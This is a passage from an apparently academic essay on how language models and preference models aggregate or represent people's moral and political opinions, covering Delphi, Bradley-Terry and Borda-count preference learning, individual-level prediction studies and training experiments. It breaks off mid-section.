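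Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to judge an ox's weight was very close to the truth. They think it is a category error to treat morality the same way, because no measurement can settle a moral question. For example, most people in some parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people, and a model of majority judgment could learn that prejudice as correct. Their last objection is that nobody is responsible for Delphi's verdicts. Someone who disagrees with a crowdworker can ask for reasons, but the verdicts come from a supposed common sense that no individual holds or answers for.

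In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues answer that people can report moral beliefs without endorsing them. Their example is the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the results by country. Nobody thinks its staff are recommending the majority view. On conflicting judgments, they note that moral philosophers routinely start from inconsistent intuitions and work towards consistent principles, though they admit that Delphi does not do this in the way philosophers require.

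Jiang and colleagues take no position on whether moral truths exist. They suggest that if such truths do exist, averaging many judgments might approach them, just as averaging many guesses can approach the number of marbles in a jar. This works only if the guessers' errors tend to cancel out, and a prejudice that most of them share does not cancel out. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdworkers have shared prejudices, and they want to use general principles of justice to correct for them.

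The comparison with a survey answers part of the objection. Delphi would have been much harder to accuse of prescribing if its answers had read "most crowdworkers would call this wrong". But survey researchers also publish whom they asked, how they chose them and how many gave each answer, so a reader can object that the sample is too young or notice that 45% disagreed. Delphi's users got none of this information, so adding "people think" to its verdicts would have made them descriptive but left them without adequate evidence.

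Jiang and colleagues also departed from pure description. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and checked whether Delphi agreed that each group has each right, counting any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed in 1.3% of cases, most often about poor and homeless people and people from places in conflict. The researchers then collected 200,000 more answers, many to questions about gender, race and other identities, and used them to help train a new version, Delphi+, which disagreed in 0.68% of cases. The correction was reasonable for a public system, and they describe it openly. But the developers' idea of justice helped decide which judgments Delphi+ learned from, so its verdicts are even harder to read as a neutral report of what people think.

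### Delphi takes a morality questionnaire

To find out whose morality Delphi had learned, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave it questionnaires that psychologists use on people. People answer these on a scale, but Delphi classified everything as good, bad or neutral. So the researchers reworded many of the statements in up to ten ways and scored how often Delphi's answers supported the underlying principle.

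Delphi's answers gave most weight to individual autonomy, less to religion and purity, and least to community. On a second questionnaire, its answers ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. On a third, they favored treating everyone's welfare as equally important and opposed harming some people for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's morality tends to mirror that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who supplied most of the annotations.

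The match is suggestive, but the annotators may not have caused it. Fraser and colleagues did not have the annotators' own answers to the questionnaires. For some of the datasets, they knew only that the annotators worked on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so they relied partly on research about its workers in general. They also tested Delphi after its developers had changed it to stop racist and sexist answers. The pattern could come from the annotators, the Reddit posts, the web text used to train the original language model, or the developers' changes.

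Fraser and colleagues compared Delphi's answers with people's judgments of the same situations where they could, and the match was poor. They gave Delphi 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people had rated this sort of behaviour about 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of the 16 wrong. It also condemned all five acts in a set that was disgusting but harmless, including a family eating its dead dog. Delphi's answers to the first questionnaire had centred on autonomy, and people whose morality centres on autonomy are unlikely to condemn such acts.

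Delphi may have confused "strange" with "wrong", or its answers may combine pieces of many people's morality into a set of views that no group holds. On the questionnaire, it rejected every case of harming some people for a greater good, yet it approved of diverting a runaway streetcar to kill one worker instead of five. People are inconsistent too, but Delphi was built from many people's judgments, so its inconsistency may not be one that any of them shares.

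Its answers on abortion show how little a single verdict reveals about public opinion. According to press reports, an early version responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder". Version 1.0.4 responded with "It's acceptable", though American opinion had not reversed between the two versions. In a 2021 Pew poll, 59% said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most. Legality and morality are different questions, but neither verdict reflects such a large division.

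### A formula with two answers and no rater

Preference models lose the source of a judgment in a similar way. Developers usually fit them to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score that the model gives to answer A. If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time. The formula has no term for the rater, so if Anna prefers A and Boris prefers B, it treats them as one person who chose differently on two occasions.

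Suppose 13 raters make 100 comparisons between two ways of answering questions about rent caps. Answer A takes a side, and answer B sets out the arguments. One rater makes 40 of the comparisons, and each of the other 12 makes 5.

| Raters | Comparisons | Choices of A | Choices of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prolific rater | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Three others | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Nine others | 45 | 0 | 45 |
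| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 |

Training moves the scores until the predicted share of choices for A matches the observed share, which is 55%. The sigmoid equals 0.55 when

r(A) − r(B) = ln(55/45) = 0.20

The model therefore scores A higher, although nine of the 13 raters prefer B. With one vote per rater, A gets four votes and B gets nine:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(4/9) = −0.81

The ranking reverses even though no rater has changed their mind. The effective number of raters, calculated the same way as for authors, is 1 / (0.4² + 12 × 0.05²), or about 5. If the developers had recorded who made each comparison, they could correct for this by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its rater made. The result would show what the 13 raters prefer, but how well it represented the public would still depend on how the developers recruited them.

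The next stage of training can enlarge the error. A 55 to 45 split in favor of A in the comparisons already misrepresents the raters. Developers then adjust the assistant to produce answers with higher scores, so even this slight advantage may lead it to take a side nearly every time.

### What the scores add up

The scores are harder to interpret when there are more than two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what they represent when the data has "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the preference model. Examples include the rater's mood, differences in the instructions raters received and, if developers pool the data anonymously, the rater's identity.

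They prove that the model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer, where the average runs over all the alternatives and all the hidden contexts. If p(a,b) is the probability that a randomly drawn comparison between a and b goes to a, then

Borda count of a = average over b of p(a,b)

r(a) > r(b) exactly when the Borda count of a is higher than that of b

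Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it if the answer wins less often. The scores stop changing when each answer's average predicted win rate roughly matches its actual win rate, so answers that win more often get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model that can give any score to any answer. Real preference models meet these conditions only approximately.

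Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. All the raters make the same number of comparisons.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because it always beats C. A would have won if the developers had never included C. The relative scores of A and B therefore depend partly on which other answers the developers happened to generate. This may still be an acceptable result, since B is a decent compromise that every rater puts first or second. But a developer who read the scores as "most people prefer B to A" would be wrong.

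Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understood the rule could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would lead with 55%. Some of the recorded choices would then reflect views that nobody holds. Paid raters probably rarely know enough about the other raters to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

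The comparisons also do not show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' preferences. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather get other information than read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most customers and badly hurts those who need it.

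Suppose that, in this example, 80% of customers lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per customer. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so its score is about 1.39 below that of the alternative (ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39). Giving each customer one vote doesn't fix this, because a mild preference still counts as much as a strong one. If customers could report their benefit in units, an ordinary regression would recover the average, but it is hard to get people to do this reliably, which is one reason developers ask for comparisons.

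As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that something hidden is affecting the choices. In a test on a real dataset where some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, the model detected the conflict between the two aims. The test mixed two sets of instructions, so it is weaker evidence that the method would detect political or moral differences between raters. The range also doesn't show which raters hold which views, which would require modelling raters or groups separately.

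### Opinions carried by neutral comparisons

Raters who compare political answers can pass on their politics directly, by choosing the answers they agree with. More surprisingly, they might also pass on their politics through choices about ordinary subjects. For example, if raters from one country favour a certain style of answer, a model might learn that style and also move towards the political views that accompany it in the model's original training text.

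Researchers looked for this effect in a small experiment reported on an internet forum. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbots' answers, and selected raters in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They left out conversations about values and controversial subjects. For each country, they collected about 600 pairs of answers that a rater had given clearly different scores.

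They then trained four copies of a small language model with half a billion parameters, one on each country's pairs. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model itself instead of training a separate preference model first. This method also uses the sigmoid of a difference between two answers, with no term for the rater. They then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with the public's answers in all four countries.

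They found no reliable sign that a copy moved towards the opinions of its raters' country. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, all four copies scored about 0.74 against American and British opinion and between 0.70 and 0.72 against Chilean and Mexican opinion. The British copy scored 0.0024 higher against Chilean opinion than the Chilean copy did.

The researchers also calculated an "own-country advantage", which is a copy's similarity to its raters' country minus its average similarity to the other three. It was +0.022 for the American copy, +0.021 for the British, −0.033 for the Chilean and −0.016 for the Mexican, and all the confidence intervals included zero. This measure is misleading because identical copies would produce much the same pattern. If all four copies had similarities of 0.74 to the United States and Britain, 0.70 to Chile and 0.72 to Mexico, their advantages would be +0.02,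 +0.02, −0.03 and −0.01. A fairer test compares different copies on the same country's opinions, as in the Chilean example.

The evidence that the copies picked up the raters' writing preferences is also weak. On neutral prompts, the American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. These were the only reliable differences among 22 features of style, and if the features were independent, chance would produce three or more about one time in ten. A classifier used to tell the two copies' texts apart was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its accuracy ranged from 46% to 61% across parts of the data.

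The experiment used a very small model and only 600 pairs per country, so its failure to find an effect doesn't rule one out in a commercial assistant that learns from far more data. The Chilean and Mexican results also rest on fewer survey questions than the American and British ones. More importantly, the researchers sorted raters by country because PRISM does not record their politics, so the experiment does not test whether conservative and progressive raters in the same country would produce different models.

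A better experiment would recruit raters by their political views, have both groups compare the same neutral answers, and train a larger model on each group's choices. It would also train a pair of models on comparisons of political answers. If the method detected a difference between those two models but not between the neutral pair, the lack of a difference between the neutral pair would be much more convincing.

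## Telling one person from a group

Suppose a pollster asks everyone in a town whether the council should cap rents and whether it should run the buses. Half the residents answer yes to both, and the other half answer no to both. A model of the town outputs yes to each question 50% of the time, the same rate as the residents, but draws the two answers independently.

| Rent caps, council buses | Town | Model |
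|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 25% |
| No, yes | 0% | 25% |
| No, no | 50% | 25% |

Half of the model's respondents have mixed views, though nobody in the town does. The OpinionQA measure would still give the model a perfect score, because it compares answers one question at a time. The model also can't use what it learns about a resident. If a woman says she wants rent caps, she must also want council buses, but the model still puts the chance at 50%. It commits the ecological fallacy by treating the town's average as her view.

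A better model might answer yes to both questions half the time and no to both half the time. It would match both the town's totals and its combinations of answers. But without information about which side a resident was on, it would predict that resident's answers correctly only half the time.

Matching totals and combinations doesn't even require a language model. A Gaussian copula is a statistical method that draws correlated numbers from a bell curve for each invented respondent. It then turns each number into an answer, using cut-offs that give every question the right totals. For two questions that each split 50/50,

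P(same answer to both) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between the numbers. If ρ is 0, half the invented respondents have mixed views, and if ρ is 1, none do. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, treats a copula fitted to human answers as the most important comparison to beat. It also includes a method that draws each answer independently, which is the strongest of its simple methods on distributions and the weakest on correlations.

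Language models can also make simulated people too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study of simulated philosophers whose answers to different questions were too strongly correlated. It also cites a study in which a copula did as well as the best language models.

### Predicting a person's other answers

A more direct test is to show a model some of a person's answers and ask it to predict the rest. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) uses this test with IndieValueCatalog, a dataset of 93,279 people's answers to 253 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers rewrote the answer options as 929 statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". In a coarser version, they merged options on the same side of a question,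 which left 567 statements.

For each of 800 people, a model saw up to 200 of the person's statements and tried to pick the statement that person had chosen on each of 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three sets of 39 questions. On the coarser version, models from 2024 were right about 55% to 65% of the time.

| Method | Coarser version | Finer version |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
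| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, told only demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, shown 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer in the world sample | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small model trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

GPT-4o with 200 of a person's statements did worse than a rule that gives everybody in the world the same answer. The rule had the advantage of using the real answers of about 92,000 other people, which GPT-4o did not receive. Even so, an accuracy of 63.5% is no evidence that a model captures much about a person. In the last two rows, methods that used both the person's own answers and other people's beat the worldwide answer by about 10 points, so there was more to learn.

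Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics alone can't precisely describe someone's values. GPT-4o's results support this only weakly, since it did about as well with demographics alone as with 50 value statements (60.6%), and adding demographics to the value statements made no significant difference. The trained models are better evidence. The one trained on demographics was right 67.4% of the time when tested with demographics, and the one trained on value statements was right 73.5% of the time when tested with value statements. These scores are about 2.5 and 8.5 points higher than the worldwide answer's.

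The models also predicted some groups better than others. To measure this, the researchers took the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups in each of 13 demographic categories, such as income, and averaged the results. One version of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were both 63.7% accurate, but accuracy varied more across groups for GPT-4o (2.87 points) than for Llama (1.94). A smaller Llama model did best on people from Oceania and worst on South Americans, and training it on the survey raised its accuracy by 13 points for people from Oceania and 18 for South Americans.

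A model may be more accurate for one group than another because the group's members give similar answers, even if it is no better at telling them apart. All the respondents from Oceania were New Zealanders, and their answers were more concentrated on a few options than answers from other continents. A model could do well there by predicting the most common New Zealand answer for every respondent.

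In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write profiles of 480 survey respondents from 12 countries. When a profile summarised all of a person's answers, the model could reproduce 90.8% of them, which shows only that the summary preserved the answers. When they removed a whole subject from the profile, such as religion or migration, and tested the model on that subject, accuracy was 57.4%. Profiles in the style of IndieValueCatalog scored 52.1%. When they removed demographics as well, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 54.8%, so demographics helped a little where direct evidence was missing.

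These figures aren't comparable with those from 2024, because predicting a whole missing subject is harder and the scoring rule is different. Wang and colleagues also compared their profiles only with other kinds of profile, so it is unclear whether 57.4% beats guessing the most common answer in each person's country. They found that accuracy was lower where people's answers varied more, as one would expect if the model relied heavily on common answers.

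### When demographics work as a name tag

The people who label text for AI training often disagree, partly along group lines. White annotators are on average more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but concluding that a particular white annotator will do so would be an ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing an annotator's group improves predictions of that person's labels, using toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans, with about 22 labels per person.

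The basic model had a separate final layer for each annotator. Another version added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A control version kept the added layers but shuffled the annotators among the groups. If the groups carried extra information, the version with real groups should have beaten the shuffled one, but it didn't. On women's labels, for example, F1 was 62.2 for the basic model, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. No difference was significant for any group.

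Group averages might still help with people whose ratings the model has never seen. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B on 2,614 people's ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. Some copies of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

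When the model predicted how annotators from its training data would rate new texts, their demographics improved the predictions and their ID numbers improved them much more. Neither made much difference for annotators it hadn't seen. A new annotator's ID number couldn't help, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to rate texts.

Orlikowski and colleagues found the explanation by comparing annotators with rare and common combinations of characteristics. Demographics mainly improved predictions for annotators whose combination was unique. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model can use that description to identify her. For common combinations, the gains were neither large nor consistent. Testing only on annotators seen in training would have suggested that the model had learned about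 groups, when it had mostly learned to recognise individuals.

The annotators in both studies were American, and most of the texts were not about the groups being compared. Group membership might matter more when, for example, gay people rate homophobic posts.

In an older study, accuracy depended on whether researchers kept users or conflicts out of training. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, predicted the verdicts of 13,000 users of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. With unfamiliar users, most methods were about 85% accurate, including one that received only the user's ID. An unfamiliar ID carries no information, so that accuracy must have come from other users' verdicts on the same conflicts. With unfamiliar conflicts, accuracy fell to 66–70%. About 71% of all verdicts cleared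 the poster, so a program that always did so would probably have scored about as well.

### Describing a person in words

A written description can include more about a person than demographics do, and it is easier to read than a long list of answers. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe the values behind some of a rater's past ratings. These descriptions are free text, with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language", unlike the numerical profiles that van der Meer and colleagues built from Reddit comments. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues then trained a smaller model to predict raters' other ratings from the descriptions, and tested it on raters it had not seen in training.

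They measured how much a description helps by how much less surprising it makes a rating:

surprise = −log₂ p(rating)

usable information = average surprise without the description − average surprise with it

Suppose the model's average surprise is 0.90 bits without any information about the rater, 0.70 with the rater's past ratings and 0.75 with only the profile. The past ratings carry 0.20 bits of usable information and the profile carries 0.15, so the profile preserves 75% of it. On the four largest datasets, the real profiles preserved more than 70% of the usable information in the past ratings.

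That percentage is a share of what the model could learn from the past ratings, not of everything there is to know about a person. In the example, 0.75 bits of the original 0.90 bits of surprise remain. In one of the four datasets, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, so those profiles describe an abstract value rather than a person.

Demographics usually gave only a small, insignificant improvement, except on OpinionQA, where they included political affiliation and predicted answers better than the profiles did. The researchers also sorted raters into a few clusters that each shared one profile. Four shared profiles predicted OpinionQA answers better than grouping people by ideology did, and two predicted toxicity ratings of chatbot conversations better than grouping by country did.

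On both datasets, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as a separate profile for each rater, so the individual profiles did little more than sort raters into a few groups. On a hate-speech dataset, shared profiles lost more information, so individual profiles helped more.

A profile that predicts a person's ratings well may still be wrong about why the person gave them. Sorensen and colleagues note that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the model may just pick one. They suggest letting people edit their profiles, and they leave asking people how well the profiles represent them for later work.

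### Matching a crowd that disagrees

Matching only a group's totals can also be difficult when its members disagree. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used the same Reddit forum as Plepi and colleagues. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts, and kept 1,618 dilemmas that it no longer identified as coming from the forum. People had given 51,776 verdicts on these. For each dilemma, the researchers collected the same number of verdicts from a model as from people, and compared how often each found the behaviour acceptable.

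Ten models, none newer than early 2025, came close to matching the share of people who gave each verdict on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. Their pooled verdicts differed from people's by an average of 22 percentage points across all the dilemmas and 31 points on the most divisive ones. On these, models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable". Assigning the model an age and gender, with or without a political leaning inferred from users' posting histories, did not help. The gaps with these personas were 27 to 29 points.

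The dilemmas are spread evenly from those where people split 50/50 to those where everyone agrees, so a program that called every act acceptable exactly half the time would be off by about 25 points on average. The pooled models barely do better than that.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 82% of the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35%. Russo and colleagues tried to widen the range by giving the model a different set of values for each verdict. They first counted how often each of 60 values appeared in people's explanations. Then they estimated how common each value was for each topic, using a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1:

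shares for a topic ~ Dirichlet(10 × overall shares)

The 10 controls how closely each topic's estimated shares follow the overall shares. In the standard calculation, it has the same effect as adding ten mentions to each topic, divided according to the overall shares. If autonomy makes up 5.5% of all mentions and 100 of the 1,000 mentions on one topic, its estimated share for that topic is (100 + 0.55) / (1,000 + 10), or about 10%.

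For each human verdict on a dilemma, Russo and colleagues sampled a profile that weighted each value, based on the values' shares of mentions in that topic. They put the profile in the prompt and asked the model to judge the dilemma by those values. The average gap between the model's verdicts and people's fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. The top ten values fell from 82% to 51% of mentions.

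The average of 8 points is a large improvement. The 5 points on divisive dilemmas are less impressive, because a program that always answered 50/50 would do about as well where the majority is between 50% and 60%. The researchers calculated the overall shares from all the explanations in the dataset, including those for the test dilemmas, so the method might do worse on new ones.

Each profile combines values that various people mentioned when discussing a topic, so it may contain a combination that nobody holds. The test would not detect this because it checks only the total share of "acceptable" verdicts on each dilemma. As in the invented town, the totals can be right even if none of the simulated people resembles a real one.

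### What a passed test leaves unproved

A model can also predict individuals well but get the group wrong. Suppose a model can't tell the members of a group apart, and 60% of them would answer yes to a question. It maximizes its accuracy by predicting yes for everyone. It is then right about 60% of them, but its simulated group is unanimous. If it instead predicts yes for a random 60%, the group total is right, but its accuracy falls to 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

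*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports this pattern in real surveys. Models trained on the survey data were best at predicting individual respondents' answers, but their predictions varied much less than the real answers. Of the four language models tested, Claude predicted individuals best, but others sometimes came closer to the real spread of answers. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) studied experiments in which people choose between options that differ in several features. Language models roughly matched how often people chose each feature, but they did not consistently match the combinations people chose or the choices of individuals.

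| What the model matches | What this shows | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Totals on each question | It knows how common each answer is | Whether its simulated people hold realistic combinations of views |
| Combinations of answers | Its simulated people are plausible | Whether it can tell which real person holds which views |
| A familiar person's answers to new questions | It has learned something about that person, if it beats the most common answer | Whether its totals are right, and whether it can predict unfamiliar people |
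| An unfamiliar person's answers, from a description | The description carries information about new people, if the model does worse without it | Whether it captures more than the person's group |

Predicting probabilities avoids part of the conflict between matching individuals and matching totals. If the model gives each person in the example a 60% chance of answering yes, the average is right and no prediction is overconfident. Sorensen and colleagues found that their model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that ratings it gave a 70% chance occurred about 70% of the time. But a model that gives everyone the group average is also well calibrated, so calibration doesn't show that a model can tell people apart. When the researchers used 100 profiles to simulate a group of raters, the simulation explained less than 20% of the variation in how often real raters agreed about a text.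 Some of the shortfall is noise, since only about five people had rated each text.

Modeling individual annotators can still improve predictions about the group. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models given each annotator's ID number came closer to the real spread of ratings on texts that annotators disagreed about. This worked for the annotators in the data, but to estimate a country's opinions the same way, researchers would also need to know how common each kind of annotator is there. A pooled preference model can't be tested on individuals in this way, because it gives the same prediction for every rater.

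The most informative people to test are those who differ from their group. If 90% of a group answers yes, a model that always predicts yes is 90% accurate but wrong about every dissenter. Reporting accuracy separately for dissenters would reveal this, as long as researchers also reported how often the model mistook members of the majority for dissenters.

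## Training on asserted, implied and attributed opinions

The same opinion on rent caps can reach a model in many forms. A columnist argues for caps, a tenant complains about her landlord without mentioning policy, a reporter quotes a campaigner, and a guidebook writer mentions that most people in the city want caps. Correlating documents' stances with models' stances can't show which form teaches a model the opinion. To find out, researchers write the same content in several forms, train a copy of a model on each, and give each copy the same questions.

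### Evaluation and plain description

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, assembled 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals on 100 topics, such as an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft. The passages in each pair describe the same situation and are meant to differ in only one of ten features. In a pair that varies evaluative stance, one passage praises a crew member's "impressive quick action" in freeing the animal, and the other says that the action took no longer than the standard response time.

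The researchers used two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. For each feature, they trained one copy on the 100 passages that have it and another on the 100 that lack it. They repeated this with five random seeds, which made 200 copies in all. Each copy then faced 50 questions with two prewritten answers. One answer comes down in favour of animal welfare, while the other acknowledges the concern but decides differently, for example by accepting a trade-off. Both use nearly the same words about animals, so a copy gains nothing from having merely seen more of that vocabulary. If n is the number of tokens in an answer,

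score = average over questions of [ (1/n) log p(pro-welfare answer) − (1/n) log p(other answer) ]

The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than after training on passages without it. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192* | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174* | +0.073* |
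| Emotion words | +0.171* | +0.043 |
| Evaluative stance | +0.164* | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162* | +0.029* |
| Severe harm | +0.103* | +0.110* |
| Set in the present | +0.069* | +0.069* |
| First person | +0.003 | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064* | −0.072* |
| Hedging | −0.142* | −0.095* |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. The smaller model's results fit this well when evaluative passages are compared with plain descriptions. Its score was 0.774 before training, 0.863 after training on the evaluative passages and about 0.70 after training on the plain ones. Mistral's score was 0.594 before training and rose with both kinds of passage, to 0.679 with the evaluative ones and about 0.64 with the plain ones. The difference between those last two scores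 could be due to chance.

Before any training, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. The experiment therefore shows which passages strengthen or weaken an existing leaning, but not whether any of them could create one. The significance tests compare training runs, so they account for chance variation in training but not in the choice of passages and questions.

A larger problem is that some of the features have little to do with taking a position. In the example for certainty, one version states that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that there is an animal in the shaft, and the other that preliminary data suggests there may be one. Neither version is about how to treat animals, yet certainty had the largest effect on Llama. A possible reason, which Brazilek and Dunn mention among their limitations, is that the pro-welfare answers tend to be more declarative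 and the others contain more concessions. A copy that had only learned to write firmly would favour the pro-welfare answers for their style. That would also explain the effect of hedging, though the effect of moral vocabulary is harder to explain this way. A set of questions in which half the pro-welfare answers hedge would help to settle whether the copies are responding to style.

The null result for the first person has no bearing on whether a model distinguishes a writer's own view from somebody else's, because nobody in either passage gives an opinion. In one passage "I" open the vent and find the animal, and in the other "the crew member" does.

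### Reactions that imply a belief

People often show what they believe without stating it. According to Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they remember, how they explain events and whether they try. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained only on the immediate thoughts would also change in the other respects.

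Researchers had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to 173 everyday situations from the standpoint of someone holding one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. The set for each belief had about 343 replies to the same prompts, and at most 1.2% of the replies contained a word naming the belief. They then trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, separately on each set.

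For the test, clinicians wrote 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. Nine clinically trained raters who did not know the key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief. The main result uses the 60 situations on topics the training had not covered, such as coping, memory and explanations of events. Before training, a model picks the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time, averaged over the six beliefs, because there are six replies. After training, it picked the reply for the trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time, a rise of at least 14 percentage points in every model.

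Some of this could come from training a model to talk like an ordinary person, whatever that person believes. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same prompts. The neutral replies raised the "worthy" choices by 14 to 24 points, and training on "worthy" reactions raised them by a further 5 to 17 points. For all six beliefs and every random seed, the copies trained on a belief chose it more often than the neutral copies did. These separate comparisons matter more than the average over beliefs. Neutral training can't change that average, because every choice goes to one of the six replies and any share added to one belief comes out of the others.

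A few revealing sentences might also have done all the work. To check, the researchers had two language models rate from 1 to 7 how easily a reader could infer the belief from each training sentence, and trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the easier or the harder half:

| Training sentences | Rise on the trained kind of question | Rise on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 21.3 points | 21.7 points |
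| Harder half | 17.6 points | 17.4 points |
| Random half | 22.7 points | 21.6 points |

The harder sentences had about 80% of the effect of the easier ones, and their effect spread just as fully to other kinds of question. The harder sentences still contained some clues, since their average ratings were between 2.2 and 3.2, and a model may pick up clues that the two raters missed.

The training also changed behaviour that the replies never mentioned. Wu and colleagues asked two copies of each of three models factual questions, with "I don't know" as an extra option. On questions that both copies could answer correctly without that option, the copy trained to be incapable chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the copy trained to be capable. They had predicted this effect before testing. The phrase "I don't know" occurred in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies.

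It is less certain that the models acquired a belief. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score that each reply received after the prompt "Say something.", the rise in Llama 3.1 8B shrank from about 22 points to 6, and it no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. Much of the rise therefore came from the model becoming more likely to produce such replies in any situation. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that behaves as the theory predicts. Each of their training sets also drew on only one belief, while a real person's writing mixes several. Mixing in replies from other beliefs weakened the effect specific to the trained belief more than mixing in neutral replies did.

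### One answer for a whole party

The third experiment trained models on bare answers with no writer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took questions from OpinionQA and compared the most common answers of Democrats and Republicans, of people with more and less education, and of evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 of the 1,498 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

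Half of these questions went into training, each in 25 rewordings, and the other half served as a test on new questions. The researchers made 11 versions of the training data, with the first group's answers making up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to imitate the answers. Some copies then also went through direct preference optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or both. GRPO samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the rest. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which a model gives the first and second group's most common answer,

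agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

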